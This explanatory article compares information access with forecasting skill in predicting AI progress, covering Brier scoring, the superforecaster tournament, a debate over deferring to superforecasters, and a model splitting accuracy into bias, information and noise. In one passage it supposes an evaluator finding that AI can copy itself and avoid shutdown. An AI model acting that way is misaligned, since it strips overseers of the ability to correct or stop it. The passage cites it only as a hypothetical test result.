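# Information access versus forecasting skill in predicting AI and technology

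## What is being compared and how accuracy is measured

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come from employees of the companies that build it, academic researchers, investors, and people who have done well in forecasting competitions on other subjects. Disagreement over whom to trust is largely about how much weight to give information access and forecasting skill. Information access is what a forecaster can see before forecasting, whether public sources, specialist knowledge or confidential material. Forecasting skill is the ability to turn given information into accurate probabilities across many topics. Some people think that a well-informed generalist, with good general judgement but no specialist credentials or competition record, would beat both specialists and proven forecasters if given all the relevant information, including company secrets. No known study tests that claim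 directly, so the relevant evidence comes from comparisons between other kinds of forecaster.

### One question, four forecasters

Late in 2025, someone might have asked how much annualized revenue OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of AI models, would have between them at the end of 2026. Annualized revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year. The two companies began 2026 at a combined total of about $30 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

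A superforecaster is someone who ranked at the top for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Such a person would probably start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100 percent a year. Doubling would give $60 billion. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that actual superforecasters expected $90 billion.

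A domain expert is someone with professional knowledge of the field a question is about, whatever their forecasting record. An AI researcher, for example, would know what the products can do and what limits their supply. An exchange in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) illustrates this kind of knowledge. Extending the recent trend put Anthropic at $100 billion and OpenAI at $60 billion, but Anthropic had less computing power than OpenAI. To grow that much, Anthropic would have to take computing power away from research and training or earn far higher margins.

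A company insider has seen the company's budget. Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025) put Anthropic's base case for 2026 at $20 billion. The research group Epoch AI cites investor reporting that OpenAI was budgeting for revenue to grow about 2.2 times and Anthropic for 4 times or less. Multiplying each company's revenue at the start of the year by these figures gives a total of a little over $80 billion at most. But a budget isn't quite a forecast, and a company may have good reasons to plan low.

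The well-informed generalist would have all of this information, plus customer data that no outsider sees, and would have to decide how much to trust each part. Todd, a writer on AI, is perhaps the closest real example, though Todd lacks the confidential information. Todd's median estimate for the revenue of frontier AI companies was $225 billion, which Todd now thinks may prove too high.

By August 2026 the two companies had reached $105 billion, so estimates based on the base rate and on the budgets were both too low. However, this is only one question, and a forecaster could get it right by luck.

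### Seeing, finding and judging

"Having the information" can mean several things. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) describes every question as surrounded by signals, some relevant and some not. A forecaster may fail to use a relevant signal because it was unavailable at the time, because they never looked at it, or because they misread it. These are failures of access, search and judgement respectively, and they call for different remedies.

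The other two abilities can only partly make up for a lack of access. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' predictions, concedes in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that the forecasts add little when political decisions rest on classified data.

Search matters even when all the information is public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company describes a software agent that read Amharic election results in public documents from Ethiopia's election board and monitored public Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The forecaster thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that it does research in half an hour that would take a human a week.

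In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's own investors misjudged the company's annualized revenue despite their privileged access to information. They believed it was about $70 billion, but documents shared with the company's backers put it close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Accounts of the mistake differ. According to Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?*, the investors took an August estimate of $40 billion and added growth of 70 percent. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher number counted gross revenue from partnerships, to ease comparison with Anthropic.

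The table below crosses access with skill and places each kind of forecaster.

| | High forecasting skill | Low forecasting skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Much information** | An insider or AI researcher who also forecasts well; the well-informed generalist, if the claim is right | An insider or AI researcher who handles probabilities badly; the well-informed generalist, if the claim is wrong |
| **Little information** | A superforecaster working from public sources | A member of the public who follows the headlines |

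The generalist appears twice because nobody has measured this person's skill. Much of the dispute depends on whether good general judgement includes the ability to tell a 60 percent chance from an 80 percent one. The skill of researchers and insiders is also uncertain, since a job title indicates only their access (the row), not their skill (the column). Search lets a diligent forecaster get more out of the same access, so it isn't a separate axis. A superforecaster who reads for a week can move some way towards the upper row without seeing any secret information.

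Comparing people who have the same information isolates the effect of skill, while measuring the effect of information requires people who are equally skilled. Most comparisons in practice let both vary, such as a superforecaster using public sources against an insider of unknown skill. We then can't tell from the result whether skill or information made the difference.

### The Brier score

Ranking forecasters requires scoring their probabilities against whether each event happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better.

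Suppose two invented forecasters, one cautious and one bold, had answered three questions about 2026 in advance. The outcomes are real.

| Question | Outcome | Cautious | Squared gap | Bold | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of August? | Yes (1) | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Will Anthropic's figure be above OpenAI's by then? | Yes (1) | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
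| Will OpenAI's shares be trading by the end of October? | No (0) | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.137** | | **0.22** |

The bold forecaster came closer on two questions out of three but still had the worse score, because squaring makes a miss of 0.8 count 64 times as much as a miss of 0.1. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

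Published Brier scores are not all on the same scale. The tournament that produced the superforecasters used a version that adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score on a two-way question. Even specialists confuse the two versions. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* writes out the two-sided formula for a 60 percent forecast that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would stay in power, but gives the result as 0.16 instead of 0.32. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports two-sided scores of 0.14 for the best forecaster of the tournament's second year and 0.53 for random guessing, which need to be halved for comparison with the scores in the table.

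### Why honesty pays

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating what they really believe. If the available information supports a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who announces 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for announcing certainty and 0.25 for announcing 50 percent. If the score used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, forecasters would do better by exaggerating, because the expected score would be 0.42 for announcing 0.7 and 0.30 for announcing certainty.

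In general, if the information in hand supports a probability p and the forecaster announces q, then

expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² measures the error from misjudging the information, and it is zero when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty that the information leaves open, which only better information can reduce. If an insider learns something that moves p from 0.7 to 0.95, this second term drops from 0.21 to about 0.05. Some news moves p back towards 50 percent and raises the term, but over many questions relevant news improves the score, on average, of anyone who reads it correctly. The debate over information versus skill is in effect about which of the two terms is larger for real people.

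### Same questions, same day

A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, lists scores from 0.074 to 0.115 for the median superforecaster answer on several sets of questions. Scores also depend on base rates. If change comes in only a fifth of cases, a person who answers "20 percent" every time without reading the questions will score 0.16, which is better than the score of the bold forecaster above.

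Timing can distort a comparison just as badly. Anthropic's $20 billion base case was public in October 2025. The researchers discussed compute and margins after early February 2026, when they already knew that one Anthropic product was earning over $2.5 billion a year. Anyone who answered in August 2026 had little left to forecast. Satopää and colleagues dealt with this by comparing groups on the same questions and using the forecast each person had in place 30 days before the outcome was known.

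### Why crowds do well

Aggregation means combining many people's forecasts into one, by a median, an average or a weighted formula. Suppose three people give an event chances of 50, 70 and 90 percent, and it happens. Their squared-error scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117, while the median forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09. The person who said 90 percent beat the median, but the most confident forecast may be wrong on the next question, and few people beat the median over many questions. Aggregation helps because errors in opposite directions cancel and each person may know something the others missed, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares.

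Another advantage of the median over the mean is that a few extreme answers barely change it. On one set of questions in *AIA Forecaster*, using the median instead of the mean improved the public's score from 0.1586 to 0.1450. The superforecasters' score improved only from 0.1123 to 0.1110, presumably because they give fewer extreme answers.

Comparing an individual with a group is also unfair. An insider who is less accurate than the median of eight superforecasters may have lost because combining forecasts can reduce error, not because each superforecaster is more skilled. A fair comparison matches individuals with individuals and crowds with crowds of similar size.

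### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

Most of what researchers know about forecasting skill goes back to a single competition run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* describes the goal as finding better ways to "elicit, weight, and combine" the judgements of many analysts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that five research programs competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. Questions included whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011.

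The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led. It drew on a pool of some 25,000 volunteers, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of ‘Superforecasting’*. By the end of the first year it had reached the accuracy that IARPA required for the last, and the agency went on to drop the other teams. Mellers described the method to the World Economic Forum (2015). Forecasters received new questions every two weeks and could revise their answers as often as they liked. The researchers gave some of them an hour of training in probability and put some in teams. At the end of each year they took the top 2 percent, grouped them together and named them superforecasters. (How these people compared with intelligence analysts who had classified access is a separate and more contested matter.)

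The top 2 percent of thousands of forecasters will include some who were lucky, and their scores should fall the following year. Scores fell less than one would expect. AI Impacts estimates that roughly 70 percent of the group kept their status from one year to the next, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the group stayed highly accurate for two consecutive years, across hundreds of questions. The elite teams they joined may explain part of this, since teamwork also improved accuracy for ordinary participants. But *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a related analysis of 743 participants and 199 events, also found that individual skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Predictors of that skill included cognitive ability, open-mindedness and political knowledge. Because political knowledge is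 a kind of information, selecting the top forecasters did not isolate judgement from information.

Satopää and colleagues explain that IARPA wanted something like a measure of fluid intelligence, as free as possible from specialist knowledge. It therefore chose tournament questions on subjects ranging from bond yields to Arctic sea ice to Ebola, so deep knowledge of one subject could help on only a few of them. Superforecaster status is thus good evidence of skill across unfamiliar topics, but weak evidence of how someone would compare with specialists when forecasting in the specialists' own technical field. Most superforecasters qualified through the original tournament, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes, and that tournament ended in 2015, though Good Judgment Inc. still adds top performers from its public website.

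## Four views on whether information or judgement matters more

Superforecasters have a record of predicting well on unfamiliar topics, but people disagree about how much that skill helps with AI. Some would trust proven forecasters on AI as on anything else, while others would listen to specialists. A third group thinks the people with the best information would predict better than both, and a fourth wants forecasters and specialists to work together.

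Much of the argument is about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, often called p(doom). Superforecasters put it very low. A speaker in *Are very low p doom estimates epistemically justifiable* cites an average of 0.4 percent from one study and 0.12 percent from another, which had picked forecasters for their scepticism. Many people who work on AI safety think the risk is far higher. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so the dispute is over whom to believe in the meantime.

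### Judgement first

Philip Tetlock and Good Judgment Inc. are the best-known advocates of the view that judgement matters more. On this view, accuracy comes mainly from habits that carry over between topics, such as starting from base rates and not claiming more certainty than the evidence allows. Mellers, Tetlock and others wrote in 2017 that the superforecasters' accuracy was "driven at least in part by skill, rather than luck". Yagudin quotes the passage in the discussion of *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities [a forum name] and Yagudin, 2022), which reviews evidence from outside AI.

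Good Judgment stresses method as much as talent. Its post *Not So Fast* describes discussion and updating as essential to how superforecasters work, and cites randomized trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. The post replies to claims that AI now matches superforecasters on ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute benchmark. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster lists "excellent calibration, restraint (knowing when not to be confident)", and robustness across odd kinds of question as what will be hardest for AI to match, but does not list subject knowledge.

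The other half of the case is that expertise helps less than people expect. Noah Birnbaum, a University of Chicago student who writes about epistemology, shares many of the doubts about superforecasters but summarises the argument for them. Birnbaum writes that the world is very hard to predict and that "expertise is often overrated in complex domains". When an outcome depends on many causes, knowing one of them in depth may add more confidence than accuracy. If the best available evidence supports a 60 percent chance, a generalist who says 50 percent adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, while an overconfident specialist who says 90 percent adds 0.09.

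Even in AI, some of the largest questions are only partly technical. For AI to cause extinction, people would have to lose some kind of struggle, and someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of how governments and armies would respond. The speaker who cited the low extinction estimates concludes that "we should defer quite a lot" to superforecasters.

### Domain knowledge first

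Thomas Larsen writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and forecasts of advanced AI. In a 2026 forum post, Larsen argued that superforecasters' views on AI and its risks should be "basically no update", meaning that they should hardly change anyone's mind. Larsen accepts four grounds for deferring to other people and argues that none applies to superforecasters.

A visibly good track record is one reason to trust a forecaster, but it has to be in the exact domain, since people with good views on their own field often have crazy ones outside it. Superforecasters are often good at geopolitics, but Larsen says they have consistently and massively underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Larsen also points to a public competition to forecast AI progress in 2025, where the top scorers whose names Larsen knew all seemed to be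 specialists in AI risk. This is weaker evidence, as Larsen partly admits, because counting familiar names is a biased method and superforecasters may not have entered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the competition's median forecast was also mostly good, though it was 20 percentage points too low on one test.

Larsen anticipates the objection that benchmarks exaggerate AI's effect on the world, and replies that superforecasters would probably have done no better on a measure like revenue. Larsen knew of no systematic forecasts by them that could test this, but the superforecasters did underestimate OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, which supports Larsen's guess on one question.

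Another reason to trust someone is that they belong to a group with a strong filter for true beliefs. If a mathematician tells Larsen something surprising about mathematics, Larsen tends to believe it without following the proof, because mathematicians can check each other's work and the profession selects people for being correct. Larsen gives the same trust to physicists on settled results and engineers on how cars work, but less to philosophers and sociologists, whose claims are harder to verify. Larsen considers the filter for superforecasters much weaker than the one for mathematicians, and thinks superforecasters' poor results on AI far outweigh any evidence the filter provides.

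Larsen would also trust someone who consistently makes sound arguments on a subject, even about conclusions whose reasoning Larsen can't fully follow. The few superforecasters Larsen has talked to seemed smart and reasonable but didn't know much about AI. Their main argument was that new technologies have a low base rate of causing extinction. Larsen thinks this is the wrong comparison, because superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be more like a new, smarter species than an invention. Larsen suggests that readers who doubt this impression of superforecasters talk to one and see whether the arguments hold up.

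The last reason to defer to someone is that they are honest and much smarter than you. Even this has exceptions, since many of the smartest people a few hundred years ago were superstitious. Larsen thinks superforecaster status is no better a reason to defer than a perfect score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

Larsen also objects to deference in general, arguing that when everyone adjusts to everyone else's opinion, fewer people think of anything new, and beliefs get vaguer as they pass from person to person. Larsen would rather people gave their own views, even if this lowered average accuracy. That may be good advice for a research community, but it would apply just as well if superforecasters had an excellent record on AI, so it doesn't help decide who is more accurate.

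### Support from other forecasters

Eli Lifland, who posts as elifland, also works at the AI Futures Project. Lifland belongs to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a very strong record, so this critic is a capable forecaster. Lifland's main argument comes from a March 2024 comment on Tereick's *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024), which announced a charitable funder's forecasting program. Lifland pasted much of that comment into the discussion of Larsen's post.

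Lifland thinks that superforecasters vary a lot in quality, and that the title partly reflects who took the time to make a hundred forecasts on a public website. He guesses, very roughly, that 30 to 60 percent of full-time AI safety staff could earn the title if they put in the time. If so, many specialists already have the forecasting skill, and they differ from superforecasters mostly in knowing about AI.

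Lifland also argues that almost any intellectual job involves forecasting. A grantmaker who decides whether to fund an organisation is predicting what it will do with the money, and few people would expect superforecasters to do this better than the grantmaker. Choosing a chess move is also a prediction, and chess experts are obviously better at it than superforecasters. Lifland finds it very unclear where long-term AI forecasts fall between geopolitics, where generalists do well, and chess, where they would lose badly. How well superforecasters do depends, in Lifland's view, more on how specialised and complex a question is than on whether it is short-term and has a clear answer, which is the usual explanation. Technicalities and Yagudin lean the same way, though they put only a 40 percent chance on the claim that forecasting efforts on a field like machine learning should shift towards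 practitioners who enjoy forecasting.

A former employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus reported often asking superforecasters and professional forecasters about AI timelines and extinction, and often finding that they knew almost nothing about the arguments that AI might transform the world and had no interest in them. The commenter did not consider this disagreement, which would require understanding the arguments and having an answer to them. Another participant, a professional forecaster who claimed a record comparable to a superforecaster's, endorsed Larsen's post.

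These are impressions from private conversations, and the people reporting them already took AI risk seriously. But Good Judgment has published 17 superforecasters' written reviews of a report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith discussed the reviews in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and was not much persuaded by them. Still, he stops short of Larsen's conclusion. He remains unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers without persuasive arguments behind them, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven.

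### The replies to Larsen

Birnbaum wrote the main reply, which first addresses the demand for a track record in the exact domain. How AI turns out will depend on regulation, how quickly people adopt it, and what the models can do, and nobody has a verified record on all three. A "domain expert" on AI's future is often just someone who "has strong inside views in a complicated area". If Larsen's standard rules out superforecasters, it probably rules out Larsen's colleagues too.

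Birnbaum makes a similar point about selection, arguing that where claims are hard to verify, a superforecaster's opinion carries less weight, but so does one's own. Birnbaum thinks the lack of a clear expert is a reason, at the margin, to rely more on one's own view, but that people massively overrate this reason in practice. Birnbaum also thinks that combining several fairly independent opinions will usually beat a single one, even an expert's.

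Birnbaum concedes that superforecasters' wrong predictions about AI benchmarks are real evidence against them and in favour of the people who did better, including Larsen and Lifland, but questions how strong that evidence is. A few people beating superforecasters on a hard problem doesn't show that their wider worldview is right, and knowing how fast models improve on tests may be little help in predicting whether AI will escape human control. Birnbaum considers revenue forecasts stronger evidence than benchmark forecasts, but thinks it would be odd to treat even a good one as a qualification for predicting extinction.

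The charge against Larsen's test of good arguments is that it is circular. Larsen dismisses superforecasters because their arguments seem poor, but that judgement relies on Larsen's own picture of AI, which superforecasters dispute. Birnbaum adds that people who trust their own reasoning can also fall into groupthink, because their social circle shapes which counterarguments they look for. The suggested compromise is to argue from one's own view but act as though outsiders might be right.

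Larsen answered two of these points. The original post had said that strong arguments about AI make base rates obsolete. Larsen withdrew that reading and said that what matters is choosing the right base rate, and that AI resembles a new species more than a normal technology. On circularity, Larsen agreed that the dismissal starts from Larsen's own views but denied that this was a fault. Larsen argued that anyone who defers to people because they argue well has to judge the arguments personally, and that the other three grounds for deference don't depend on that test.

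The defence is valid but limited. The claim still depends mostly on the track record, because someone who doesn't already share Larsen's picture of AI has no other way to check it. Choosing a base rate doesn't settle much either, since "new species" and "new technology" lead to very different numbers and no scored forecast has yet shown which comparison is better.

### Information first

No one appears to have published a full defence of the claim that a well-informed generalist would beat both groups. One can still treat it as a hypothesis and examine what would have to hold for it to be true.

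This view is right only if the decisive facts about AI are unpublished. Companies see how their new models perform before anyone else does, and they know their own plans. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander passes on a reviewer's suggestion that AI companies already base strategic decisions on advice from unreleased models. The reviewer, who has "minimal inside information but generally good judgment", sounds much like the generalist in the hypothesis, but with too little access. If the suggestion is true, it matters for any forecast of how quickly AI will change the companies themselves, but outsiders can't easily check it.

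Alexander also gives a reason to think that better knowledge could help more on AI than elsewhere. Sports leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, so even an ideal forecaster would often be unsure who will win. Statisticians call this irreducible uncertainty aleatoric. A question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may have almost none of it. Someone who really understood AI and economics could tell whether today's methods will keep working and whether cheap AI labour will replace human work or complement it. For that person, the term p(1 − p) in the expected Brier score would be close to zero, while for everyone else it stays large.

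But Alexander's imagined "supergenius" has understanding, which isn't the same as access. A company's files may not reveal whether its next model will be much better, because the company may not know. The hypothesis is strongest on questions that someone inside the company can already answer, such as whether a finished model will come out next month.

Another premise is that specialists make poor use of what they know because they are too narrow or too invested. An engineer may understand training runs but misjudge regulators, and people whose shares or reputations depend on a particular future have a motive to expect it. These weaknesses are plausible, but a generalist with full access might develop them too. Anyone who reads a company's secrets will probably spend time with its staff and may come to share their hopes. The secrecy of information can also mislead people. In a comment on technicalities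 and Yagudin's review, a co-author of a white paper on geopolitical forecasting cites experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information and judged it to be of higher quality.

Under the hypothesis, superforecasters also start from outdated facts. In *Are extreme probabilities for p doom epistemically justified*, one speaker expects that superforecasters had no chance to study the detailed arguments about AI risk and "would update after learning more". The reply is that this "proves too much", because it would predict that specialists consistently outperform superforecasters. That reply assumes ignorance harms forecasts about equally in every field. It may do more harm in AI, because most people grow up with wars and elections in the news and have a passable idea of how they work, whereas until recently few people had a similar idea of how machine learning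 works.

Some of the staleness may come from how the comparisons are made. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench still relies on forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, largely alone and with minimal updating. Researchers can get newer forecasts by asking again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel of experts and superforecasters revisiting a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, which the panel had first answered in the summer of 2025.

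However, giving forecasters more information doesn't always make them agree. In 2025 a group from the forecasting company FutureSearch studied the models behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, after two of its authors, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, had explained them in person. The group still expected a later date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. During 2025 the authors' dates moved later, towards FutureSearch's, and in early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo moved theirs earlier again. Both sides had seen the same models, so access to the models can't explain the disagreement.

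The kind of information may matter more than the amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it to find out what would change their minds. Theoretical arguments mostly failed to persuade the sceptics, who said they would respond to real demonstrations. One of the strongest examples was an independent evaluator finding, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A company would probably see such a result first, and it could stay secret for a while. Because sceptics agree the result would move them, early access to it is a better argument for the well-informed generalist than access to more essays about risk.

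### Forecasters and specialists together

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment favours using both superforecasters and specialists. Commenting on technicalities and Yagudin's review in March 2022, he wrote that "the Boolean is 'and' as much as possible". He thinks the best results come from combining superforecasters' calibrated probabilities with specialists' knowledge of the subject.

Hatch's firm has a commercial interest in the answer "and", because a client who accepts it still has to pay for the forecasters. The firm's use of ForecastBench also calls for some caution. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters "lead across the board" against AI, but Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects that the benchmark gives today's models completely different questions from the ones superforecasters answered. If that objection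 is sound, it weakens the evidence for the superforecasters' lead as much as the evidence for any claim that AI has caught up.

People without that interest have reached similar conclusions, though they mean different things by combining. Lifland would like panels on AI risk to include specialists and very strong forecasters, and ideally as many people as possible who are both. The white paper's co-author sees forecasting platforms more as a way to find good experts than as a way to beat experts, and considers them more reliable for this than looking for a PhD. This approach would use tournaments to select among specialists rather than average their forecasts with those of generalists.

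Whether averaging helps depends on how the two groups go wrong. Let a and b be the average squared errors of two forecasters, measured against the probability that the best available evidence supports, and let c be the average product of their errors. Then

average squared error of the midpoint = (a + b + 2c) / 4.

If the errors are unrelated, c is zero, and the midpoint beats the better forecaster as long as the worse one's squared error is less than three times as large. With squared errors of 0.02 and 0.04, the midpoint scores 0.015, which is better than either forecaster. With 0.02 and 0.08, it scores 0.025, which is worse than the better forecaster alone. Larsen and Hatch disagree, roughly, about whether superforecasters are beyond this threshold on AI, with Larsen in effect saying they are.

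Averaging can't help when both groups err in the same direction. Todd found that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress, which suggests this has happened.

### The questions of fact

Much of the disagreement comes down to things that evidence could settle, at least in part.

1. **How much of superforecasters' advantage comes from information?** If they win mainly by finding more facts, someone with better access might overtake them. If they win with the same facts as everyone else, the case for judgement is stronger.
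2. **Have analysts and experts beaten generalist forecasters outside AI?** The judgement-first view predicts that secret files and professional knowledge add little. Lifland would expect the answer to change with how specialised the question is.
3. **Who has been more accurate on AI and other technologies?** Larsen's case needs superforecasters to have done worse than specialists, and on more than benchmarks.
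4. **How have well-informed observers and company insiders done on AI?** They are the nearest thing to the generalist of the hypothesis, although insiders are also invested in the outcome.
5. **What does extra information do to the same forecaster?** The information-first view needs a large gain in accuracy. Its critics expect confidence to grow faster than accuracy.
6. **Would a generalist with full access beat both groups on the same questions?** No known study has tried this, and the answer would depend on how the test handled access, skill and the size of each group.

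## How much of superforecasters' advantage comes from information

In the IARPA tournament, better information explains about a sixth of superforecasters' advantage over untrained volunteers, according to a statistical model by Satopää and colleagues. Lower noise explains half, and lower bias explains the rest. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, and bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low.

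The result seems to favour judgement over knowledge. But "information" in the model isn't the same as information access, so we need to look at how the model works before concluding anything about secrets or specialist knowledge.

### Two coins

The paper introduces the model with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability that both tosses come up heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should say 0.25, the base rate. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 0 if it is tails and 0.5 if it is heads.

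A biased forecaster might think the coin comes up heads 60 percent of the time. They would forecast 0.36 before seeing any toss, or 0.6 after seeing heads on the first toss. A noisy forecaster might mistake a toss from another game for the first toss of this one, so their forecasts jump between 0 and 0.5 based on irrelevant information.

The paper doesn't score these forecasts, but the expected Brier scores are easy to work out.

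| What the forecaster sees and believes | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always 0.25 | 0.188 |
| The first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.125 |
| The first toss, but believes heads has a 60 percent chance | 0 or 0.6 | 0.130 |
| An unrelated toss, mistaken for the first | 0 or 0.5 | 0.250 |
| One real toss and one unrelated toss, mistaken for the two real ones | 0 or 1 | 0.250 |

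The last forecaster has real information but still does worse than the one who sees nothing, because they trust the irrelevant toss as much as the relevant one.

The model separates information from noise by comparing the variance of forecasts with their covariance with the outcome, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. For the person who sees only the first toss, both are 0.0625, so all of the variation in the forecasts is useful. The forecasts in the last row have the same covariance but a variance of 0.1875, so the remaining 0.125 is noise.

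### The hidden variable

For real events, the model replaces the coins with a hidden variable, Z\*, which adds up everything that pushes the event towards or away from happening, including things nobody could know yet. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. Z\* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1 and a mean, μ\*, set to match the base rate. If events of this kind happen 20 percent of the time, μ\* is −0.84.

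Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of Z\*, called Z. Three numbers describe the readings of a group of forecasters:

- Bias, μ, is the average of Z minus the average of Z\*.
- Information, γ, is the covariance of Z with Z\*. It runs from 0 (no idea) to 1 (everything there is to know).
- Noise, δ, is the variance of Z minus γ, or in other words the variation that doesn't track the outcome.

The forecaster then has to turn the reading into a probability. The model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, so they take Z at face value. As they see it, Z\* equals Z plus whatever they haven't seen, and that unseen part has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − γ. The probability that Z\* is above zero is then

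forecast = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Better-informed forecasters draw bolder conclusions from the same reading. If Z is 0.5, a forecaster with γ = 0.32 says 73 percent and one with γ = 0.60 says 79 percent.

The assumption that people are unaware of their noise is needed to distinguish noise from a lack of information. If forecasters knew how noisy they were and corrected for it, their forecasts would look exactly like those of a noise-free person with less information, in the amount γ²/(γ + δ). Satopää and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people who want a good Brier score will already have removed any errors they know about.

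### Sharing out the gain

Superforecasters differ from other people on all three components, and the effects interact. More information helps a careful forecaster more than an erratic one, so the share of the advantage attributed to each component depends on which one you change first.

The paper gives an extreme example with a base rate of 50 percent. One group has no information and unlimited noise, so it answers 0 or 1 at random and scores 0.5. Another group is perfect and scores 0. If the first group gets full information first, its score stays at 0.5 because the noise still overwhelms the information. Removing the noise then accounts for the entire 0.5 improvement. In the opposite order, removing the noise lowers the score to 0.25 and adding the information lowers it to 0, so each accounts for 0.25.

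The paper averages over every possible order, which gives what game theorists call Shapley values. In the example, information gets 0.125 and noise gets 0.375. With three components, there are six orders. This divides the credit fairly, but the shares don't show what would happen if only one component changed.

### What separated superforecasters from the rest

The main comparison uses the forecasts people held on 140 yes-or-no questions 30 days before each outcome. Untrained individuals had an average Brier score of 0.19, and superforecasters averaged 0.08. The researchers coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 20 percent of the time. The untrained individuals would have done better by answering "20 percent" to every question, which would have scored about 0.16.

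Superforecasters had nearly twice as much information as untrained people (γ = 0.60 against 0.32), and the difference in noise was even larger (δ = 0.28 against 1.02). About two-thirds of the variation in superforecasters' readings was related to the outcome, compared with about a quarter for untrained people. Untrained people also tended to expect too much change (μ = 0.36), while superforecasters expected slightly too little (μ = −0.09).

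According to the model, lower bias cut the untrained group's expected score by 15.0 percent, better information by 8.1 percent and lower noise by 23.5 percent. Better information therefore accounts for about 17 percent of the total reduction (8.1 of 46.6). The evidence that superforecasters had more information and less noise is very strong. The evidence that they had less bias is weaker, with an estimated probability of 90 percent.

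Satopää told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that about half of the improvement came from reducing noise and roughly a quarter each from better information and less bias. Information's share is smaller in the published figures for this comparison.

The tournament also randomly assigned people to receive probability training and to work in teams. The table shows how much each component reduced the comparison group's expected score. Information's share is calculated from the other columns.

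| Comparison | Questions | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Information's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained and trained | 191 | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Teams: untrained and trained | 87 | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 11% |
| Untrained: individuals and teams | 87 | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 14% |
| Trained: individuals and teams | 191 | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 21% |
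| Trained teams and superforecasters | 140 | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 19% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 140 | 0.19 to 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 17% |

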